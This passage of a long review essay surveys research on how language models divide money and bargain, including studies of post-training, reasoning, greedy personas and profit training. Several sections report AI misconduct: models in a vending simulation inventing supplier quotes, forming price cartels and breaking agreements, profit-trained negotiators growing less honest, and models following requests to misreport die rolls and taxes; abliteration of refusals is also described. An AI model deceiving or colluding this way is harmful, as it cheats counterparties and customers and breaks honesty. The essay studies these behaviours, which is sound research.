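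Paying at zero risk helps nobody, because the money disappears into the pool, so neither concern for the other players nor caution can explain it. More likely, the group target and the number of rounds suggest an obvious division, and the models follow it. Deleting the two phrases that hinted at an equal split didn't lower the payments, perhaps because the models could work out the same number from the target. When Huynh and colleagues added a sentence saying that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk.

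Most of the models in the study have something like a default toward fairness, but it favors an even split, including when that does no good. Huynh and colleagues chose the kind of model that firms might run in large numbers, so the developers' strongest models may behave differently.

### When an equal division is not the best one

When there are several goods or terms to divide, equality can conflict with other standards, and a model's choice shows which one it favors. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three goods, worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person, here called Ana, and 35, 40 and 25 to another, Ben.

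| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana and Ben | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal value for both |
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Best result for the worse-off person |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | Highest total value |

Equal value here requires throwing good 2 away. Hosseini and Khanna gave problems of this kind to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. The models acted as outside planners with no stake in the result, so neither self-interest nor the risk of refusal could affect their answers.

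People often chose the division with the most equal values. The models rarely did, even though the prompt asked for the fairest one. They more often chose a division in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. When the prompt didn't ask for fairness, they mostly chose the division with the highest total value, which is nearly the opposite of being fair by default if fairness means equal outcomes.

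Models may fail to divide things equally partly because equal divisions are hard to find. When Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of finished divisions, both consistently picked the equal one. These models date from 2024, and newer ones might well construct the equal division themselves.

Negotiators have to find good terms as well as divide the gains. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated deals over goods, food deliveries, rides and apartments. Buyer and seller, both run by the same model, bargain over the price and over terms such as delivery time or the length of a lease. Each knows only its own preferences. The prompts also tell each agent to estimate the other side's limit before it writes, so the simulations don't show how models negotiate when left to themselves.

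The measure of quality multiplies the two sides' gains. If *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest possible surplus, the score is 4*bs*. It reaches 1 only when the two sides realize the whole surplus and split it equally. For a surplus of $60:

- A split of $30 each scores 1.
- A split of $50 and $10 scores 0.56.
- A deal that wastes $20 and leaves each side $20 scores 0.44.

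The equal but wasteful deal scores lower than the lopsided one, so a low score isn't by itself evidence of unfairness. Liu and colleagues combine this measure with small bonuses for reaching a deal and for reaching it quickly, for a maximum score of 100.

The agents usually reached a deal, but the deals were mediocre. Depending on the model, only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, far below the 35.7% of $100 games that failed in Noh and Chang's study, though the agents in that study had clashing personas. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3, and on average the five models' deals left 33% to 43% of the possible surplus unrealized.

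Liu and colleagues also counted the deals that were both efficient and fair. Their fairness standard was lenient, since a split of about 72 to 28 would still pass if the deal wasted nothing. Even so, no model met both standards in more than 8.9% of its deals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the full surplus most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but only 8.5% of its deals were both efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%. About 60% of Claude's efficient deals were therefore unfair by this standard, compared with about 44% of GPT-5.4's, although Claude was by far the more cooperative of the two in Affonso's games.

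## Does safety training cause the fairness?

Noh and Chang suggested that built-in guardrails might make models play fair. If so, a base model, which has no guardrails yet, should play less fairly than the assistant built from it. Researchers have compared the two on cooperation, though not on dividing money, and the results mostly contradict this prediction, with base models often cooperating more. Post-training does change how models play, but in both directions, and nobody has traced the changes to safety training in particular.

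### What each explanation predicts

If refusal training, the narrowest kind of guardrail, produced the fairness, a base model would have no special tendency to be fair, and removing a post-trained model's refusals would remove its fairness too.

Helpfulness training leads to the same prediction for the base model, but the post-trained model should be most generous toward whoever it treats as the user. Helpfulness training is a common explanation of cooperative play. Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, a system for writing up odd model behavior in the style of medical case reports, gives "cooperative behavior from RLHF helpfulness training" as an example of a trained tendency. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of learning from human preferences.)

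If models instead learn norms of sharing from human text, the base model should already be fair, and post-training could strengthen or weaken that tendency. Finally, if the wording of the game is responsible, changing the words should change the models' behavior even when the payoffs stay the same.

| Explanation | Base model | Post-trained model | What should remove the fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
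| Refusal training | Not especially fair | Fair | Deleting the refusals |
| Helpfulness training | Not especially fair | Fair or too generous, mainly toward the user | Making clear that the counterparty is not the user |
| Norms in human text | Already fair | Fair, perhaps more or less so than before | Different text in the first stage of training |
| Wording of the game | Fair when certain words appear | Fair when certain words appear | Neutral words |

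The last two explanations overlap. A word such as "cooperate" can only trigger something the model has already learned, and it probably learned most of that from human text.

### Cooperation before and after post-training

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tested seven families of open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages: the base model, the model after instruction tuning on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. In each game, copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, and the models could see either the last two or the last forty rounds.

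With forty rounds visible, the post-trained models cooperated less on average in all six games that had a cooperative and an uncooperative option. Averaging over the payoff settings gives these rates for five of the games:

| Cooperative choice | Base | After instruction tuning | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay into a pot that benefits everyone | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Take little from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
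| Pay a cost so that the others gain | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer for a task that one player must do | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The gap widened when the models could see more past rounds. Showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by only about 1 point in the base models, but by about 8 points after instruction tuning and 11 points after the later stage. Most of this change was already present after instruction tuning, so learning from human preferences is unlikely to be its main cause.

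Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one player cuts back after a partner defects, the partner sees this and cuts back too, and neither readily starts cooperating again. In a separate test, they showed post-trained models saved records of play from the common-pot game. Seeing these records lowered contributions even when the prompt announced the final round, by an average of 16 points after instruction tuning and 12 after the later training stage, though the effect varied widely between model families. In the final round, a player always gets back less than it contributes, whatever happened before, so the models seem to have been reacting to the other players' earlier behavior.

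One exception is the InternLM2 family, where the longer record hurt the base model most, by 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 and 2.8 after post-training. Another is a seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, which showed the opposite pattern. Two players each claim an amount, and if the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus an equal penalty for the higher. Both do well if they claim high amounts, but each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average claim rose from about 40 in the base models to 67 after instruction tuning and 62 after the later stage.

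A more serious problem is that some of the base models may not have been playing the games. Three of the seven contributed to the common pot 98% to 100% of the time, however little they got back. One of these, SmolLM2, cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five games in the table, but in the traveler's dilemma it claimed close to the minimum, which is the least cooperative choice. This looks more like a tendency to pick a particular answer from the list than like generosity.

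These three families strongly affect the averages. Without them, the contribution rate for the common pot is 28% for the base models, 38% after instruction tuning and 47% after the later stage, so post-training appears to *raise* cooperation. Dropping the most cooperative base models necessarily lowers the base average, so these aren't better estimates, but they show how much the result for this game depends on which families are included. The result for the donation game, where a player pays so that the others gain, is more robust. Post-training lowered giving in six of the seven families, and the average still falls from 23% to 16% and then 13% when the same three are excluded.

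Some of the decline may also come from better play, since a model that responds more to payoffs will also respond more to the gain from defecting. As contributing to the common pot became more expensive, contributions fell by about 10 points in the post-trained models and 3 in the base models.

Selling a bicycle to a stranger is closer to a single decision than to 200 rounds, and the evidence on single decisions is thinner. For all seven families, Liu and colleagues compare only the two post-trained stages. In the common-pot game, the later version contributed about 9 points more often than the instruction-tuned one in a single decision, but about 1 point less often in repeated play. They report single-decision rates for a base model in only one family, Nemotron. Its cooperation rate across the five games in the table fell from 55% in the base model to 40% after instruction tuning, then rose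 to 56% after learning from preferences. This gives little sign that safety training causes the cooperation, though it comes from only one family of small models.

None of the seven games in *CoopShift* involves haggling over a price. As with Affonso's models, a model that rarely cooperates does not necessarily demand a large share when bargaining. So *CoopShift* is good evidence that post-training does not reliably make models more cooperative, but only indirect evidence about whether it makes them favor equal shares.

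### Reading a decision layer by layer

Another approach is to look inside a model while it decides. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Normally the model turns these numbers into probabilities for the next word only after the last layer. With a method called the logit lens, researchers can apply that final step after any layer to see which word would be most probable if the model stopped there.

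Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used it on the prisoner's dilemma, with "Cooperate" and "Defect" as the two options. The post-trained version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers, leaned toward "Defect" for the first 24 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% just before the end and fell to 39% in the last layer. In two larger post-trained models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the probability also rose late, to 97% in both, but finished at 82% and 59%, respectively.

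The base version of Llama 3 8B had a stronger tendency to cooperate than the instruction-tuned version. Its probability of cooperating passed 60% by layer 13, peaked near 99% and stayed high to the end. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have weakened an existing tendency, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety training caused the fairness. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos think the tendency comes from human writing, which is mostly cooperative in tone, but they present this as an interpretation, not a measured result.

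The comparison covers only one pair of models and used an earlier set of prompts. With those prompts, the post-trained model's peak had been about 80%, so the readings are fairly sensitive to the details of the prompt. "Cooperate" was also the first option listed. In games with neutral labels, the shape of the readings depended on which label came first, so the base model may partly have been favoring the first option.

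The internal readings only sometimes matched behavior. When the models had to answer in one word, Llama 3 8B defected in about 98% of rounds and the two larger models always cooperated, consistent with the final readings. When the models reasoned step by step, Llama 3 70B nearly always defected despite having the highest final reading, which contradicts Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's claim that the final readings match the models' play in that condition too.

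They did show that one component of the small model's activations at layer 22 controls the choice. Setting it to different values moved the probability of "Cooperate" smoothly from 0% to about 93%. However, when they repeated the search on new prompts, they found a different component that had little effect, so it's unclear what the first one represents.

### What happens without the word "cooperate"

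Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt one step at a time. Deleting the sentence that named the equilibrium, hiding the name of the game and rescaling the payoffs made little difference to the three larger models they tested, which still cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds. Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" reduced cooperation much more, to 52% in Llama 3 70B, 36% in Qwen2.5 32B and 47% in Qwen2.5 72B. The late surge inside Llama 3 8B disappeared.

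The small model cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt called the game the prisoner's dilemma, in 51% when the name was missing, and in 100% when the name was missing and the payoffs were rescaled. It had probably learned that defecting is the textbook answer to a famous game, and did not work out the answer from the payoffs.

They also generated 48 new games with neutral labels, six of them social dilemmas. In those six, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, compared with 100% in the original game. Even without the loaded words, the models weren't expert strategists. Llama 3 70B, for instance, didn't come close to an equilibrium in any of the 48 games.

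This is strong evidence that wording drives cooperation in these models, and we should be suspicious of any study that tells a model to "cooperate", "share" or "split" and reports that it is fair. It does not show that wording explains everything, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most rounds of Affonso's games despite their neutral labels. The larger models in the word-label study also stopped cooperating when they faced the defecting 8B model, so the word alone did not keep them cooperating.

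The label test also covered only post-trained models. If the base model lost its tendency to cooperate when the labels changed, that tendency would have come from word associations in human text. If it kept cooperating, it would either have learned something more general about how people treat one another or be favoring the first option again.

### Predicting people is not the same as playing

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studied actual bargaining, but it tested how well models predict human behavior. It compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the history up to that point and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The better predictor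 in each pair was the model whose probabilities correlated more closely with what people did.

After pairs with unusable or very poor predictions were excluded, the base models predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained models in 22. The base models led 75 to 4 in alternating-offers bargaining and 25 to 1 in price negotiations. The result held across ten versions of the prompt, including ones that told the model to be fair or selfish. In one-shot games, however, the post-trained models led 57 to 14. They also led 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but the base models led 82 to 4 from the second round on.

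These scores measure prediction, so they don't show which model would bargain more fairly. A model could correctly predict that a seller will refuse $60 for the bicycle after an insulting bid, and still accept $60 when it is the seller. Likewise, a player that follows the equilibrium strategy perfectly could be very bad at predicting ordinary people.

The result makes it more plausible that models learn bargaining norms from human text. Base models have evidently learned a lot about how people haggle over several rounds, including how they retaliate and return favors. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training hides some of this knowledge, because human raters reward answers they approve of, such as cooperative and fair ones.

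That would be an argument for a training effect, but they did not measure whether post-trained models predicted fairer behavior. Another of their measurements fits the idea rather poorly. In one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with Nash equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28 on average). The equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so "normative" in the paper's title can't simply mean fair.

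### Refusals and pretraining

The obvious way to test the effects of refusal training is to remove the refusals and see what else changes. Hobbyists already remove them to make "uncensored" models. In a procedure called abliteration, they find the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and delete it from the model's weights. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared edited models with the originals on predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, a task that neither refused. The edited models made noticeably different predictions.

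This is a draft by one independent researcher, and forecasting a share price involves no counterparty and nothing to divide, so it can't establish whether refusal training makes models fair. But it is a useful warning to anyone who tries the same edit with bargaining. A model might bargain harder afterward as a side effect of the editing, even if its refusals had nothing to do with its fairness.

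In a literature review in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, Singh (2026) writes that Bhattacharya and colleagues showed that bargaining fairness emerges from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Singh gives no model, game or before-and-after comparison to support this, and elsewhere cites the same work for a different point, that language models struggle with commitment and legitimacy in high-stakes settings. Singh's own experiments don't test the claim, because they concern a system that recommends settlements. Without the underlying evidence, the claim is worth following up but shouldn't count as a finding.

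### The case for a training effect

The best argument that post-training matters is that models from different developers behave differently, even though their base models probably learn from broadly similar text. Text alone seems unlikely to explain the wide range of cooperation rates in Affonso's study, or the sharp changes from one version of a product to the next. Post-training is a plausible cause, although the models also differ in size, in the exact text they learned from and in how much they reason before answering.

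Comparisons within single model families give some support to the idea that safety training causes the fairness. In the Zephyr family that Liu and colleagues tested, contributions to the common pot rose from 48% in the base model to 54% after instruction tuning and 89% after preference training. Since these are three stages of one model, differences in size or original training text can't explain the rise. In the donation game, however, the same preference training lowered giving from 27% to 15%.

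The Nemotron family is another example, which Liu and colleagues followed through four further stages of training. After the preference stage, its developer rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. Average cooperation across five games then rose from 56% to 67% in single decisions, and from 39% to 53% in repeated play with forty rounds visible. Both rates exceeded the base model's 55% and 46%. Obeying constraints has no obvious connection with fairness, so a developer may make a model more cooperative without intending to.

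*CoopShift* also leaves out the models for which a guardrail explanation is most plausible. It covers small open models that learned from example answers, preferences and rewards. It doesn't separately test character training, the likeliest guardrail, and it includes no Claude model. When a Claude model running a small shop gave away too many discounts, Anthropic suggested helpfulness training as a cause. It is quite possible that one kind of post-training makes Claude more generous while another kind makes small open models less generous.

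The evidence therefore counts against a general rule that post-training creates fairness. It could still do so in particular models, and commercial developers are best placed to test this because outsiders rarely have access to their base models.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

*CoopShift* compares stages of training but doesn't separate the effects of each stage's components. The word-label study varies the wording but barely tests the base model. A better experiment would combine the two approaches and use real bargaining.

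An experiment to test this would start with several copies of one base model and give them the same short instruction tuning, so that they could follow the rules of a game. The tuning examples would contain no refusals, haggling or advice about sharing. One copy would then get refusal training, another would learn from ratings of helpfulness, and a third would get character training. A fourth would get the same amount of extra training in something unrelated, such as arithmetic, to show what extra training does by itself.

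Each copy, along with the original base model, would then sell the bicycle to a programmed buyer who makes the same bids every time. The model would know both reservation prices, so that it could work out the equal price of $70. The researchers would vary three things:

- **The user.** In some sales the buyer would be the person typing to the model. In others the seller would be the user, and the buyer's messages would arrive as forwarded text.
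- **The words.** Some prompts would mention sharing or a fair price, and others would describe the same payoffs in neutral terms.
- **The power to refuse.** In some versions the buyer could walk away. In others the model would simply set the division, as in the dictator game.

If refusal training were the cause, only the copy with that training would move toward $70, and deleting its refusal direction would undo the change, while deleting a random direction of the same size should not. If helpfulness were the cause, the price should drop when the user is the buyer, perhaps well below $70, and rise again when the user is the seller. If the norm came from human text, the base model should already settle near $70 when the prompts are neutrally worded. If wording were the cause, the price would be near $70 only in the prompts that mention fairness or sharing.

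The base model would be the hardest to test. It may not follow the instructions, and sample negotiations in the prompt could teach it the split that researchers want to measure. Researchers could instead give it a list of prices and record the probability it assigns to each, as in the prediction study, while changing the order of the list to check whether it favors certain positions. The training data of newer base models also includes a lot of text by and about AI assistants, so these models may imitate a polite assistant before anyone trains them to be one. Presenting the same sale as a conversation between two people and as a conversation with an AI would show how much of the fairness comes from this imitation.

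## Can instructions, reasoning or further training remove the fairness?

A principal who wants a tougher negotiator can tell the model to be greedy, choose a version that reasons before it answers, or train it further to maximize profit. All three have changed how models behave in experiments, but they don't all win the principal a larger share of the surplus.

### Telling a model to be greedy

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, play 2,700 ultimatum games over $10. They prompted each player to be "greedy", "fair" or "selfless". A refusal normally ends the game, but here the same proposer could make up to five offers before both players got nothing. Since the proposer makes the last offer, it could in theory take nearly the whole $10.

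Proposers told to be greedy understood the instruction and chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, but on average they settled for only 60% to 64% of the money. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70%, a rule of thumb drawn from experiments with people, and they suspect that the models fell short because they were trained to cooperate. But the 70% standard applies to opening offers, while the 60% to 64% is what the proposers had left after bargaining. A proposer could follow its instruction perfectly, open by asking for 80% and still end up with 62%. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no base models for comparison.

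They later repeated the greedy and selfless conditions with four newer models, playing ten games per pairing. Without any added reasoning instructions, greedy proposers got these shares of the money in the deals they closed:

| Greedy proposer | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 85% |
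| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% | 83% | 67% |

GPT-5.2's 47% does not by itself show that a fairness default survives a direct order to be greedy, because two equally stubborn bargainers may well end up near the middle even if neither cares about fairness. In those games, the model played against another copy of GPT-5.2 with the same instruction to be greedy. It opened every game by asking for at least 70%, and the offers its opponent refused would have left that opponent with only about $3 on average.

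These models followed their persona instructions rather literally, so weak compliance isn't a good explanation either. Claude Opus 4.8 took 90% from selfless responders in the first round. When it was told to be selfless, it offered the entire $10, and copies told to be fair typically refused this several times before accepting.

Some tendency toward equal splits remains. Against fair or greedy responders, Claude Opus 4.8 held out until the fifth round in nearly every game and then split the money equally, although in theory its position was strongest then. As with human proposers, this could reflect either fairness or an attempt to avoid refusal. GPT-5.4 nano showed less of this tendency, but it failed to reach a deal in a fifth of its games against greedy responders.

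So the instruction reliably changed what the models asked for, but their results depended mostly on the other side. Noh and Chang's disagreeable personas also did well against yielding opponents. Instructions can have less effect outside such games. In Project Deal, an experiment with real trades, telling agents to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference.

### Reasoning before answering

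Yadav and colleagues also had some proposers think through both players' beliefs, desires and intentions before making an offer. Against selfless responders, this lowered the greedy proposer's share from 80% to 58% for GPT-5.2 and from 85% to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8's share hardly changed. These figures are rough, with ten games per condition, but they provide no evidence that more reasoning increases a model's greed.

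Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found nearly the opposite in models without a persona. They first tested GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game for four players. Each player either keeps a sum or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally. If everyone puts in $10, each gets back $20. But a player who keeps the $10 while the other three contribute ends up with $25, so each player always earns more by keeping the money.

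In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Most of the drop had appeared by five or six steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example that Li and Shirado give, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". In that example, the model was following its own advice to be selfish as well as thinking for longer.

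They then compared four pairs of models, one in each pair built or set to reason before answering, with 100 trials per game:

| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
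| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Reasoning lowered every figure in the table, but it reduced equal division much less than cooperation. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of its dictator games. The average and spread of its gifts match what we would see if it gave exactly half in the other 84%. So o1 apparently still split evenly in most trials, even though it had almost stopped cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

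Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish unfairness. In the ultimatum game, the smallest share GPT-4o would accept averaged 10%, compared with 7% for o1, a difference that could easily be chance. The average was 22% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10% for DeepSeek-V3. When another player had cheated a third party, GPT-4o paid to punish the cheat in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more in this game than the non-reasoning versions. Reasoning therefore has no consistent effect on how a model responds to a bad offer.

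In repeated games, selfish play reduced what groups earned. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while the others contributed, but each additional o1 player lowered the group's total.

Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Affonso found that DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result, and that a standard and a reasoning version of Gemini hardly differed. Models can also fail to cooperate without reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested four models on the prisoner's dilemma with explicit reasoning switched off. Three cooperated in practically every round, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99% when it could see one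 past round to 25% when it could see eighty.

The newest comparison, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. "Generous" opponents rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. "Extortionate" ones cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while they took advantage of it. The reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and 18% with extortionate ones. Overall, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. Claude's rate was 57% in both generations.

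De Melo and colleagues warn that the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training. They asked the newer models to explain each decision, but did not ask this of the older ones in the main runs. Another of their tests suggests that the older models partly misunderstood such games. When cooperating earned more whatever the other player did, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always cooperated.

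Even the reasoning models differed from one another in the last round, when their choices could no longer affect future play. Against a generous opponent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation. All three reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't explain these differences.

### Training on profit

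Further training has the clearest effect on prices. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained mostly over groceries. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

In the first test, five models negotiated without extra training, each playing both buyer and seller. When both sides knew both reservation prices, buyers got 50% to 56% of the surplus, whether or not the models reasoned first. That is fairly close to an equal split, though the prompts may have contributed, since the sample seller persona hoped for only "a modest profit".

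Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had already been through ordinary post-training. It negotiated against a copy without this extra training and was rewarded with its share of the surplus, or with nothing if there was no deal. When only the trained side knew both limits, training the buyer lowered the price by 45% of the surplus, and training the seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. For the bicycle, with its $60 surplus, a 45% shift would be $27.

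With one of the two methods, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer would have been better off walking away. This is exploitation in the strict sense, and it might work less well against an opponent that keeps track of its own limit.

Training on profit also made the model less honest, although the reward had no term for lying. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the negotiator's own interest). The trained buyer's score fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72. A second judging model also found drops in honesty at every price level tested, but only one author checked the transcripts, reading 20 negotiations.

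When the researchers trained a single model to play both roles, prices moved in the seller's favor rather than settling at an even split. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available surplus. As with Noh and Chang's disagreeable agents, the losses from failed deals could outweigh the gains from better terms.

The experiment used one small model with its reasoning switched off. Larger models might respond differently, but the result shows that further training can easily remove an ordinary assistant's moderate bargaining.

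### Rules against lying

If pressure to earn more makes models dishonest, a principal or developer might try to forbid dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested several prohibitions, though in a die-roll task and not in bargaining. People instructed an agent to report ten die rolls, with each reported point worth one cent. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and ten reported sixes earn 60 cents.

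When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents mostly refused, even though they were paid to comply. In a second task, agents declared income taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. The models complied less often there, but cheating was still each model's most common response to a request to cheat. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

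The researchers then added one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting this particular result is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting it "under any circumstances". They put the message either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions. The flat ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best in both tasks. In the tax task, the specific reminder in the system prompt had no clear effect. The messages were most effective on GPT-4, the oldest model.

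For a seller model, the equivalent of the flat ban would be a rule such as "never state a false lowest price or invent another buyer". A request to "be fair and honest" is closer to the general reminder. Nobody in this study tested such rules in a negotiation, and they might limit lies without changing the price. A principal who wants the model to lie has no reason to add the ban, so the company running the service would have to add it.

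Many principals may never ask for a lie directly, because a broad instruction to make money lets them benefit from cheating without requesting it. In another of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls. When they instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full honesty.

### Simulated shops told to make money

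Andon Labs, an AI safety company, gives models such an instruction in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists pricing, stock and bargaining with suppliers among the model's tasks. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs tells the model in its prompt to "do whatever it takes" to maximize the balance.

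Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that other distributors had quoted much lower prices. A newsletter from the business magazine Inc. reports that the model invented these quotes and also organized a price cartel with rival shops. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude finished the year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2.

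Later Claude models did not all behave this way. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, but it used none of their deceptive tactics and earned less. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the later Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote. It was also the only model to propose fixing prices in a contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

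In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in a vending machine simulation, competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that it broke 11 agreements with competitors. The trouble started when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Some of the broken agreements were to fix prices, so customers may have benefited when they were broken.

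These runs show that character training doesn't always keep a Claude model from taking advantage of others, and that successive models from one developer can behave quite differently when given the same goal. They don't show how much the lies earned, because the balance also depends on choosing stock and setting prices well, and the reports include no comparison run in which the same model had to make money honestly.

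### Does dishonesty pay?

The grocery experiments come closer to an answer because they measured honesty and the division of the surplus in the same deals. In some experiments, only one side knew both reservation prices. In theory, the informed side should take most of the surplus. The informed models did mislead their counterparties, with average honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

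The informed side still got the smaller share. An informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller got 29% of the surplus and its uninformed buyer 70%, and all five models showed the same pattern. In about two thirds of the negotiations, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other's real limit because it didn't know where that limit was. The informed side knew that a deal was possible and made concessions to secure it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 without messages, so each side saw only the other's prices. The uninformed side still got the larger share, which means that most of the effect came from the offers, not the messages.

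Messages mattered more after training on profit. Without them, the trained Qwen buyer lost almost all of its price advantage. The trained seller kept its high prices, but in one setting its agreement rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. Messages had evidently helped the buyer get a better price and the seller get its demands accepted.

Training on profit is the only method tested that clearly moved the price against an ordinary opponent, and it also made models less honest. Telling a model to be greedy raises its demands, but this increases its share only if the other side gives in. Reasoning made several older models keep more in the dictator game, but there is little evidence that it wins them a larger share in haggling. The prohibitions changed how honest models were, but their effect on price is unknown.

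A principal who wants a firm but honest negotiator would probably have to train for both firmness and honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Liao and colleagues that used a falsehood detector to penalize lying in a much smaller bargaining model. They did not penalize lying in their own training, so we don't know how much of the trained model's gain would remain if they had.

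## Do fair or agreeable models lose to hard bargainers?

A negotiator that aims for an equal split usually has to estimate the midpoint from the other side's offers, which a hard bargainer can skew in its own favor. In experiments, models that concede without getting anything in return lose to tough opponents, while models that keep to a limit or retaliate lose much less.

### How a low bid moves the middle

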